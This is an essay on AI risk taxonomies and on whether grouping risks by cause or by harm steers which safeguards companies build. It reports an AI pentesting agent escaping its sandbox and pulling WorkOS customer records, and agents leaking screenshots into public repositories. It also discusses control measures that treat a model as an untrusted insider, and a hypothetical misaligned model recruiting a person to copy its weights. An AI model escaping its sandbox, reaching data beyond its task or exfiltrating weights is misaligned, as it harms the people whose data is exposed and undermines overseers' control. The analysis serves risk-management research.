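# Whether organizing AI risks by cause or by harm changes which mitigations get built

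## Harms, hazards and causes, and the places where a countermeasure can act

An AI risk framework sorts the ways artificial intelligence can hurt people into categories and usually attaches tests, duties or countermeasures to them. Laboratories, standards bodies, governments and academics all write these frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 published taxonomies. Some list harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Some list hazards, which are dangerous conditions such as a model that can write malware. Others list causes, such as a hostile user, a model's mistake or a bad decision about where to install the system. It is an open question how much the choice of what to list matters, and in particular whether a company that classifies a risk under "privacy" builds different protections from one that classifies the same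 risk under "attackers".

A break-in at WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to developers, illustrates the options. On October 25, 2026, an outsider began using one of the company's internal sales tools without permission, and on October 30 pulled customer records from it in bulk. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), WorkOS noticed the unusual volume of queries, traced it to the tool and removed public access. WorkOS published its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), while it was still investigating, and included observations on AI-assisted attacks. Four days later, in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company traced the access to a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its test environment. The researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks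 with ARTEX, a framework for AI-run penetration testing (probing computer systems for weaknesses), and said they never meant the agent to access WorkOS.

The harm here is a loss of privacy, because someone with no right to the records had them. The hazard is broad access to data, because an outside agent could reach a tool that gave access to a store of customer records. The cause is harder to identify. The researcher's account rules out a malicious instruction. A model error fits, since the agent went after a target outside its task. Careless deployment also fits, because the researcher's sandbox had a way out and WorkOS listed four security gaps that let the agent in. The incident can have more than one of these causes.

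Similar harm can occur without an intruder. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A list of harms would group these leaks with the WorkOS case, while a list of causes would probably separate them. The fixes differ, because closing a tool to outsiders does not stop an agent with legitimate access from publishing what it sees.

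### What the words mean

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. There a hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. (Standards for managing whole organizations use a looser notion, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an objective.)

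That definition of harm leaves out privacy and discrimination, so AI work needs a wider one, in which harm is the injury, loss or violated right that someone suffers. A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm, a cause is what starts the harmful events, and a pathway is the chain of events from cause through hazard to harm. A framework is harm-centred, hazard-centred or cause-centred depending on which of these its main categories describe.

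Sources use the word "hazard" differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses it for conditions that can result in a system producing harm, and complains that AI authors use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts from the ISO/IEC wording but counts a model's capabilities as the hazard, and concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". For WorkOS, the hazard could therefore be the exposed records, the agent's skill at getting into systems, or, in the OECD's sense, a near miss in which an agent reached the records but copied nothing.

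"Harm" is also used inconsistently. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) found that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although by the definitions above it is at most a hazard. They also found that the International AI Safety Report describes their own organization's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. A framework's label is therefore poor evidence of its structure, and the only safe way to determine that structure is to check what its categories list.

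### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers use a standard drawing, the bow-tie diagram, to show how causes, hazards and harms connect. CCPS and EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the chemical and energy industries, starts with a hazard and places the "top event", the moment when people lose control of that hazard, in the middle of the diagram. Lines connect threats (causes, in the terms used here) on the left to the top event, and preventive barriers sit across those lines. Consequences are on the right, behind barriers that reduce the damage once the event has happened. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* gives the example of a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine. An ignition source or an explosive atmosphere is a threat, and restricted access and anti-static precautions are preventive barriers. Fire parties, magazine sprays and lifeboats are barriers on the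 right, which reduce the damage.

For an agent that works with customer records, a sensible top event is "records leave the company's control". The main families of mitigation then relate to that event roughly as follows.

| Family | How it works | Where it acts on the customer-records bow-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate check blocks certain inputs or outputs of a model | Left: it stops a planted instruction on the way in, or masks personal details on the way out |
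| Safety training | Developers train the model itself to behave differently | Left: the agent declines to pass records on, or stops when a task drifts out of bounds |
| Access control | A limit on who may use a model, or on what an agent may reach | Left, at the hazard itself: the agent can leak only what it can reach |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the system as it runs | Left if an alarm halts the export in time, right if it only cuts the export short |
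| Organizational rules | Approvals, named owners, required tests, incident plans | Both sides, often by keeping the other measures in working order |
| Outside resilience | People and institutions beyond the developer limit the damage | Right: customers change passwords, banks watch for fraud |

A countermeasure's position on a bow-tie depends on which event is chosen as the top event. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) sketches a bow-tie in which the top event is a model providing information on how to make bioweapons. Filtering the training data is on the left, and censoring the model's output is on the right because the model has already produced the answer. If the top event were instead a user receiving the answer, the same output filter would be preventive and belong on the left. The position of human oversight also varies. In *The Role of Risk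 Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), where the top event is people losing effective control of a powerful agent, oversight is on the right with incident response and internationally coordinated shutdown protocols. In an ordinary office product, a person who approves each deletion before it happens is a barrier on the left.

Counting the barriers in the drawing can also mislead. Every barrier on a path has to fail or weaken before the full consequence occurs. If two barriers each miss one attack in ten, both miss one in a hundred, but only if their failures are independent. CCPS and EI warn about common causes of failure, such as a budget cut that degrades several barriers together. In AI products, the same attack may get past both an input filter and a checking agent if both run on language models.

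*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how often people propose each family of countermeasure. It lists 831 measures extracted from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 127 involve testing and auditing, 125 risk management procedures, 50 post-deployment monitoring, 23 access management, and 22 content safety controls (the nearest match to filters). Another 9 involve model alignment, the nearest match to safety training. As Saeri and colleagues point out, these figures count mentions and don't measure importance or adoption. The documents also mostly address organizations that build or deploy the most capable models, which helps explain why they give less attention to what purchasers, users and affected communities could do.

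A full bow-tie would, in principle, make the choice of framework harmless because it contains the causes, the hazard and the harms together, but CCPS and EI are explicit that the method does not find hazards. The analyst has to start from an existing list, and that list may steer which countermeasures get considered. A team that starts from causes may think first of ways to block each one, while a team that starts from harms may think first about the people affected and how to limit their losses. Whether teams behave this way is an empirical question.

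### Three views of what the structure does

The strongest view is that a framework's structure largely determines what organizations build. Chin's tables show how that could happen. He lists six groups of measures for intentional risks, including customer checks, disruption of malicious use and stronger cybersecurity. For unintentional risks he lists two, better accountability mechanisms and analysis of why incidents happened. If an analyst classes the WorkOS leak as unintentional, as the researcher's account implies, cybersecurity falls under the other heading, even though weak security let the agent in. Chin offers these measures only as broadly relevant and adds pathway models to find more specific ones, so a careful reader would still find cybersecurity, but a hurried reader might not.

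Advocates of quite different structures claim that theirs will improve how risks are managed. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists more effective risk management as one benefit of a clear list of harms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that a table running from causes to effects will lead to better mitigations, because designers can then either prevent a cause or soften its effect. (STPA, system-theoretic process analysis, is a method for finding how control over a system can become unsafe even if no part fails.) These claims give reasons to expect that a structure influences which mitigations get built, but they are not measurements of that influence.

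A more moderate view holds that the way risks are organized sets a default for which mitigations get built, and that money, law and available tools can override it. The best support comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 IBM developers of agent products. Each developer ranked five risks, then filled in a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had tried to mitigate. When asked about priorities, 11 mentioned regulatory compliance and 9 considered matters such as whether an off-the-shelf solution existed. One developer ranked the exposure of personal data to external tools high because clients always worry about it. Twenty-two cited engineering cost as an obstacle, and 15 described limited ownership of risks in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. The controls were largely familiar security measures: 11 developers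 cleaned the data flowing in and out of the agent, 9 restricted which data or tools it could reach, and 7 required a person to confirm or revise its actions.

That is good evidence that cost and law weigh heavily, but weaker evidence about structure, because every participant got the same diagram and nobody knows what they would have written on a different one. Developers also sometimes ranked a risk higher because nobody understood how to mitigate it, so a lack of tools can raise a risk's priority even though it makes the risk harder to fix. Lee and colleagues suspect that structure did have an effect. They suggest that job losses and privacy got less attention partly because the available ways of identifying risks focused on product utility, adoption and deployment.

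The sceptical view is that a framework's structure has no independent effect on which mitigations get built, because people write frameworks around measures they already have. Google DeepMind's researchers drew their four risk areas with the available kinds of mitigation in mind. Chin counts capabilities as hazards partly because this fits the capability tests that leading developers already run. WorkOS removed public access to its tool before it published any account of the cause, but this was an emergency, when anyone would use the most readily available measure, so it is weak evidence of how companies plan.

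Saeri and colleagues' collection includes many measures with no stated risk, which would be odd if risk categories generated measures. This further hint is faint, though, because only 4 of the 13 documents lack any link between measures and risks, and those four contribute 71 of the 831 measures. An author can also have a risk in mind without writing it down.

### What would tell the views apart

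The cleanest test would give similar teams the same incidents, budget and catalogue of measures, and change only the headings under which the risks appear. If the headings direct what people build, the teams' choices should still differ after they learn the prices and legal duties. If the headings only set defaults, the choices should differ at first and then converge as the teams learn these constraints. A sceptic would expect no difference even before then. A small study that found no difference would not prove the sceptic right, because it might have missed a modest effect. Choosing a measure on paper is also very different from paying engineers to build it.

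Dates give a rough test of whether a risk category led to a mitigation. A category cannot have produced a filter that was already running when the category was written down. It could still influence later choices, since a scheme based on last year's filters might lead next year's team to keep buying filters. It would be stronger evidence if an organization regrouped its risks and then built something different while its budget, legal duties and tools stayed the same.

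Categories that have no ready measure are worth watching for the same reason. Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide the leakage of personal data into three mechanisms: a model reveals details that someone entered while using it, a model repeats details from its training data, or one customer's data appears in another customer's session. They had built tests for the first two and listed the third without one. If auditors build that test because the category is listed, the structure has had some effect, but if no one builds it until a cheap tool is available, the tool is the better explanation.

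Comparing real frameworks requires the same facts about each: what its categories are, who is responsible for each category, which measures follow, which are missing, and whether the measures existed before the framework. Every comparison should also check whether cost, law, business incentives or existing tools explain the measures instead. Missing measures need the most care. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that the bow-tie technique gives no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient, so a gap in the diagram could be an oversight that the categories encouraged, a measure that nobody can yet build, or another organization's responsibility.

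## When grouping can change a choice: a worked example and experiments on people

Regrouping the same risks can change which measures a company buys, even when everyone involved knows all the facts and reasons correctly. As an invented example, suppose a company sells an AI agent and expects it to cause 120 units of loss a year (a unit could be $1 million). The company can sort that loss by harm, into cyber damage, fraud and loss of privacy, or by cause, into misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Misuse means a person deliberately uses the agent to do harm, against the company's intent. Misalignment means the agent itself knowingly acts against that intent. Mistakes are errors that neither a person nor the agent meant to make.

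| Yearly loss | Cyber damage | Fraud | Privacy loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Misalignment | 15 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Mistakes | 5 | 7 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |

The company can choose from six measures. A cyber filter cuts cyber damage from misuse by 60%, and a fraud filter cuts fraud from misuse by 60%. Vetting customers cuts all loss from misuse by 40%. Safety training cuts all loss from misalignment by 50%, and checks on the agent's actions cut all loss from mistakes by 50%. Faster software patching cuts all cyber damage by 50%, whatever caused it. The effects multiply, so if the company both vets customers and patches faster, the 30 units of cyber damage from misuse fall to 30 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9.

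This is what each measure would save if the company bought nothing else:

| Measure | Cyber damage | Fraud | Privacy loss | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | All loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filter | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Fraud filter | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Customer vetting | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Safety training | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
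| Action checks | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Faster patching | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 |

Suppose three managers each own one harm, and each may buy the one measure that most reduces the loss in their own category. The manager for cyber damage buys patching (25), the manager for fraud buys the fraud filter (12) and the manager for privacy buys action checks (12). If the managers own causes instead, the manager for misuse buys vetting (24), the manager for misalignment buys safety training (12) and the manager for mistakes buys action checks (18). A single planner who can pick any three measures buys vetting, patching and action checks. The table below shows the remaining loss in each case. Each sum adds cyber damage, fraud and privacy loss, in that order.

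| Who chooses | Left from misuse | Left from misalignment | Left from mistakes | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of harms | 15 + 8 + 10 = 33 | 7.5 + 3 + 6 = 16.5 | 1.25 + 3.5 + 12 = 16.75 | 66.25 |
| Owners of causes | 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 | 7.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 12 | 2.5 + 3.5 + 12 = 18 | 66 |
| One planner | 9 + 12 + 6 = 27 | 7.5 + 3 + 6 = 16.5 | 1.25 + 3.5 + 12 = 16.75 | 60.25 |

The owners of harms and the owners of causes agree on only one purchase out of three, yet the totals they leave differ by a quarter of a unit. So the choice of framework can change which measures a company buys without making it noticeably safer or less safe overall. Of the 20 possible sets of three measures, the two groups end up with the second and third best. An average set would leave a total of about 72.

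The grouping does change who bears the loss. When managers own harms, 23.75 units of cyber damage and 28 units of privacy loss remain. When they own causes, 28 units of cyber damage and 21 units of privacy loss remain. People whose records the agent might leak are therefore better off in the company with no privacy manager. That manager could buy only one measure, whereas vetting, training and action checks each protect privacy a little.

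Both groups of owners miss the best set because each group passes over a measure whose benefits are spread across its categories. Patching saves 25 units, more than any other measure, but that saving is split among the owners of causes as 15, 7.5 and 2.5, and each of them has a better option. Owners of harms pass over vetting for the same reason, since its saving of 24 units is split among them as 12, 8 and 4.

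### When the headings start to matter

The headings make no difference to the planner as long as she knows every figure, can spend the money anywhere and cares only about the total. The nine figures add up to 120 whether she adds the rows or the columns first, and a measure saves the same amount whatever it is called.

Grouping matters once a company attaches an owner, a budget or a threshold to each category. Suppose the company requires a measure for every category that causes at least 25 units of loss a year. All three harms qualify. Among the causes, misuse and mistakes qualify, but misalignment, at 24, does not, so the rule doesn't require safety training. If the company listed all nine combinations separately, only the cyber damage from misuse would reach the threshold, and the rule would not cover 90 of the 120 units. Splitting a budget equally among categories has a similar effect.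 If the categories were causes, a third of the money would go to misalignment, which produces a fifth of the loss.

Managers could fix some of this by talking to each other. If the manager for misalignment bought patching instead of training, the total loss would fall from 66 to 60.25. But the loss in that manager's own category would rise from 12 to 16.5, so the manager would have to be generous or have a boss who rewards reducing the total. Lee and colleagues' interviews with IBM developers suggest that this obstacle is realistic.

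Modest changes to the figures can make either structure look better:

- If the fraud filter cut fraud from misuse by only 35%, it would save 7 units. The manager for fraud would prefer vetting, which saves 8, and the owners of harms would arrive at the planner's set.
- If safety training cut misalignment by only 30%, it would save 7.2 units. The manager for misalignment would prefer patching, which saves 7.5, and the owners of causes would arrive at the planner's set.
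- If patching cut cyber damage by only 30%, the manager for cyber damage would buy the cyber filter instead. The owners of harms would then leave 72 units, while the owners of causes would still leave 66, now the best that any three measures can do.

If each cause produced only one kind of harm, the two lists would differ only in their category names, and the owners would make the same choices. The example therefore can't show that one structure is better in general, but it does show that grouping can steer choices without any error or bias, through a rule that ties decisions to categories.

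### What people leave out when a list leaves it out

The managers in the example know all the figures, but real teams have to estimate them, and the list they see affects their estimates. The classic evidence is a 1978 experiment that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. A group of 93 college students saw six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures each one accounted for. Two smaller groups saw the same tree with three of the six causes missing. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities.

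Someone who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing causes' share into "all other problems", but participants moved few of those percentage points. The researchers then repeated the test on professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Who saw a shortened tree | Missing causes | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
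|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The rest went to the causes still listed. Students who saw the first shortened tree attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% among those who saw the full tree. In another study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. If risk teams behave the same way, a framework with missing categories could reduce the total safety budget as well as skew how it is divided.

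On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved about 16%. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. The groups were small, so the exact difference is uncertain, but experience seems to have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

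The experiment in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, a reprint of the original paper, also varied the number of branches in the tree, from four to eight. People rated a branch as more important when it was presented as two separate branches, whereas adding detail under the branches had only small effects. On that evidence, a framework with separate headings for malware and phishing would draw more attention to cyber misuse than one that listed both as examples under a single "cyber misuse" heading.

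Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for why people fail to fill the gap. The first is availability, meaning that people judge a cause to be common if examples come easily to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. The second is ambiguity about which heading a cause belongs under. The third is credibility, meaning that people might sensibly assume that whoever drew the tree had already listed the main causes. Russo and Kolzow found strong support for availability and some for ambiguity, but could trace none of the effect to credibility. Ambiguity is a familiar problem with AI incidents such as the WorkOS break-in, and an analyst who isn't sure where an incident belongs may give it too little weight under every heading.

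A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), complicates the availability account. People who came up with more reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Producing many reasons felt hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare. This held mainly for people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking a novice team to brainstorm a long list of "other risks" could therefore lead the team to judge those risks less likely.

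Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer professional risk analysts a different explanation. They found that people's probability estimates lean toward an even split across the events the analyst lists, and they suggest that people start by giving each event an equal chance and then adjust too little. If so, cutting the tree from seven headings to four should pull each estimate toward 25%. But this can't fully explain the fault-tree result. It predicts an estimate for "other" between 25% and the correct 46.8%, yet the students gave it 14.0%, and the other two groups with shortened trees also ended up below 25%. Something else must have lowered the estimates for the catch-all category, and availability is the obvious candidate.

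Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reran several earlier experiments on even splitting with 603 Americans recruited online. The questions differed only in wording. In one version, people estimate the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, yes or no. In the other, they estimate the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Most of the results held up, though with weaker effects. One result that did not hold up came from the only experiment in the set where people made a decision instead of estimating a probability. In the original, 23% of people took a risky option when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that difference, so wording that changes people's estimates may not change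 their choices.

### Spreading money across categories

Other experiments measure choices directly by asking people to divide money or goods. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports six studies of partition dependence, the tendency to divide things differently when the same options are grouped differently.

In the best known experiment, participants divided a university's financial aid budget among six bands of family income. One version of the form had five bands up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other had one band up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told participants that the bands were arbitrary and that they could give any band 0% or 100%. Participants with five low bands gave 95.9% of the money to families earning up to $75,000, while those with one low band gave 47.7%. An even split across the bands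 would have given those families 83% and 17%, so participants favoured poorer families on both forms, but switching forms still shifted about half the budget.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the study with 121 people at Wesleyan University and got almost the same figures (94.7% and 49.4%). Financial aid had been a subject of protest there, and they had expected strong opinions about it to weaken the effect. The effect also remained in a second experiment, in which another 98 people saw both versions of the form and used the last digit of their student number to pick one, so that everyone could see the bands were arbitrary.

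A study of charitable giving in the 2005 paper is closer to how companies budget for safety. When participants saw one international fund and four local ones in a single list, they gave the international fund 21% on average. When they first split the money between "international" and "local", and only then divided the local share among the four funds, the international fund got 55%. An AI company that splits its budget between misuse and misalignment before considering the kinds of misuse is following the second procedure.

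Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the six studies with 607 Americans online, using a preregistered plan. Li measured the effects in d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The financial aid effect was 2.12, against 3.54 in the original, and the charity effect was 0.43, against 1.34. An effect of 2.12 is extremely large for psychology. With an effect of 0.43, about two thirds of the higher-scoring group would be above the other group's average, if the answers follow a bell curve. The aid effect needs more caution when applied to AI, because fairness seems to call for giving every band some aid.

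Even the 0.43 may be partly due to confusing forms. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) includes a review of an early version of the plan, in which Leonardo Cohen predicted that most participants would misread the two-step charity question. It asked them to divide 100% between the two kinds of fund and then to divide 100% again among the local ones.

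Partition dependence does not appear in some simple choices. In another of the 2005 studies, people picked five sweets from three bowls. Two bowls held one kind each and the third held two kinds. People who ignored the bowls would take an average of 2.5 sweets from the two single-kind bowls combined, and people who cared only about the bowls would take 3.3. The original participants fell in between. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues repeated the test three times with a total of 219 adults (*Partition dependence in consumer choice*, 2017), and the averages were 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49. The third attempt used the same sweets and coloured bowls as the original. The researchers suggest that the original participants may have had weaker preferences or been tired from an hour of other tasks, or that the first result was a fluke.

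Li's Hong Kong replication repeated the aid, charity and wine studies but not the one on sweets, so this failure doesn't conflict with it, although Ding and Feldman present it as if it does. The results are fairly consistent if grouping matters most when people have no firm basis for choosing, since most people know which sweets they like but few know what percentage of an aid budget should go to families earning $60,000.

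An experiment with toy food supports the same conclusion. Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, asked 80 adults to share 12 food tokens fairly among four zoo animals, two with a box each and two with a shared box. The adults put an average of 6.16 tokens in the two single boxes, where 6 would mean that the boxes had no effect. With only five tokens, which couldn't be divided evenly, adults still showed no effect, but a group of 170 children did.

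### How far this carries over to expert teams

Unlike these participants, the members of a safety team at an AI company know the subject, have weeks instead of minutes, argue with each other, and pay for what they choose. The experiments give some guidance on the effect of expertise but very little on the other three differences.

Expertise helps, but it doesn't reliably protect people from these effects. The mechanics did better than the students but still missed more than half of what they should have added. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they also adjusted too little. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which primary-care providers chose a treatment for a patient in a written case. The providers chose aggressive treatments more often when the menu listed each one separately than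 when it grouped them in one row. Ding and Feldman cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which the grouping of job applicants influenced even experienced human resources professionals.

The evidence that expertise protects people from partition dependence comes mainly from the 2005 wine study, in which the effect was weaker among people with more wine experience. Li found the grouping effect again but no sign that experience reduced it. This result weakens the case for expertise less than it seems to, because a bad measure of expertise could easily hide a real benefit. The original study measured expertise by how many bottles people consumed, which Cohen criticized in his review, and someone can drink a lot of wine without learning much about it.

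The nearest evidence on organizations concerns how large companies divide investment among their divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *CORPORATE CAPITAL ALLOCATION*, note that companies with several businesses tend to subsidize weak divisions at the expense of strong ones. Economists had blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and division heads, but Bardolet and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects a general tendency toward even allocation. If they are right, partition dependence persists in expert groups that spend real money. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* also finds a tilt toward even budgets, but explains it as a way for headquarters to send its divisions a credible message. An AI company might likewise fund every category on its list so that no team feels abandoned, rather than because it misjudges the risks. The categories would still affect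 how the company divided its money, but training people to estimate risks better would not change that.

A framework can also influence experts because it carries information. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people choose one item from each of four menus, such as a charity or a film, knowing that some of them would receive what they chose. Each menu listed three items separately and lumped three others into one entry. People chose a given kind of item 36 percentage points more often when its items were listed separately than when they were lumped together. The researchers' further experiments supported the explanation that people take the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. A tendency to split choices evenly across groups can't explain the result, because each person chose only one item per menu. A safety team that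 follows a respected standards body's layout may also be taking it as a hint, and may be right to if the layout reflects what has worked elsewhere.

How much an AI framework affects a team's choices probably depends on what else the team has to go on. Prices and legal duties are firm criteria and should weaken the effect, much as knowing what they like seems to protect people choosing sweets. Estimates of how often a risk will occur are much less reliable. A mechanic sees hundreds of cars that will not start and finds out what was wrong with each, while a team estimating how often agents will knowingly defy their developers has few cases to learn from and disputes their causes. AI specialists may be closer to the students than to the mechanics on that question. Teams that use a professional hazard analysis method at least have a procedure for searching beyond their first list, which the participants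 in these experiments did not.

Showing a team two frameworks side by side may not be enough to correct for either. Xing and colleagues' participants saw both forms and still followed the one they were given. A better precaution would be to fill in a grid of causes against harms and estimate what each measure saves across the whole grid before dividing the budget. That would show the full benefits of measures like patching and vetting, which no single owner sees, although the estimates would still depend on which causes and harms the team thought to include.

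## Google DeepMind's four risk areas, grouped by who intends harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Severe harm is harm that significantly affects humanity, so a fatal crash of a self-driving car does not count. The researchers sorted risks by cause because they wanted groups of pathways to harm "that can be addressed through similar mitigation strategies". They grouped the risks by which actor, if any, intends harm, rather than under concrete headings such as cyber offence or loss of human control.

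| Area | What happens | Main driver | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | No |
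| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces | No |

The border between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system "knows" a reason for its output if that reason lies somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put it into words. Joking about death to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody has told the system about the funeral. But a lender's model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, because the bias is inside the model.

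The biased loan model fits the definition of misalignment but not its driver, since few people would call the model an adversary. Treating it as one wouldn't make its decisions fairer, but better training data might. So even a grouping designed around mitigations can put cases that need different mitigations in the same category.

The WorkOS break-in is also hard to classify. The researcher meant no harm, which rules out misuse. If the agent had information internally that it had left its test environment and carried on anyway, the break-in was misalignment; otherwise, it was a mistake. WorkOS couldn't see inside the agent to tell which it was, and would have had to close the same tool either way.

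### The measures for misuse and misalignment

To prevent misuse, the company aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. It first tests whether a model has such a capability. If the model does, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who try to get around the refusals, restrict access to vetted users and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Shah and colleagues would also like to remove the capability itself, but they say nobody has yet found a reliable way to do it. Outside the company, defenders can use AI to patch critical infrastructure before attackers exploit it.

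Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. It first tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which requires people to judge the model's outputs well, with help from other AI systems if necessary. In case that fails, it also treats the model as an untrusted insider by limiting its permissions, logging and monitoring what it does, and running it in closed environments.

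Monitoring and access control therefore appear in both plans, along with training and testing, but they do different jobs:

| Measure | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests | Teach the model to pursue the intended goals, including in unfamiliar situations |
| Monitoring | Look for users trying to reach dangerous capabilities | Look for harmful actions by the model |
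| Access control | Limit who may use the model | Limit what the model may reach |
| Attack tests | Testers act as hostile users | Testers make the model itself try to do harm |

Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from pursuing a harmful goal of its own, and restricting a model's access to company servers doesn't stop a customer from asking it for malware. This supports keeping misuse and misalignment separate. But software that reads every conversation could look for both hostile users and hostile models. If a different team owned each area, they might build this software twice or undervalue it, as the owners of causes undervalued patching in the worked example. Listing monitoring under both headings is an easy precaution against that.

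Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap, leave out some risks and are not a categorization. Their example of a mixed case is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company. They expect the right response to be mainly a combination of the measures for misuse and misalignment, and they leave measures designed for mixed cases to future work. The combination looks sensible here, since weight security and tight permissions would both hinder the theft.

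### Why mistakes and structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes very rare and should work about as well on AI mistakes. Defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop most mistakes. They admit that severe harm is rare partly because they set a high threshold for what counts as severe. They also describe two ways a mistake could cause harm that severe. An AI scientist might invent something without understanding how dangerous it is, and armies might deploy unreliable systems because their rivals are doing so.

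Google DeepMind still names four measures for mistakes. Developers can make systems more capable, keep them out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, and introduce them in stages, as self-driving car companies do. They can also add a "shield", a separate check that each action is safe before the system carries it out, which one AI system that cools data centres already has.

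Experience with monitoring supports part of this argument. Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that most of the events flagged by the company's monitors came from agents that misunderstood a task or were too eager to finish it, not from hostile intent. Tools built to catch misaligned models therefore also catch mistakes. But mistakes may be the most common problem, although some overeager acts would count as misalignment under the broad meaning of "knowingly". A company that copied DeepMind's scope into its everyday list of risks could miss a lot. In the worked example, it would miss 36 of the 120 units of loss.

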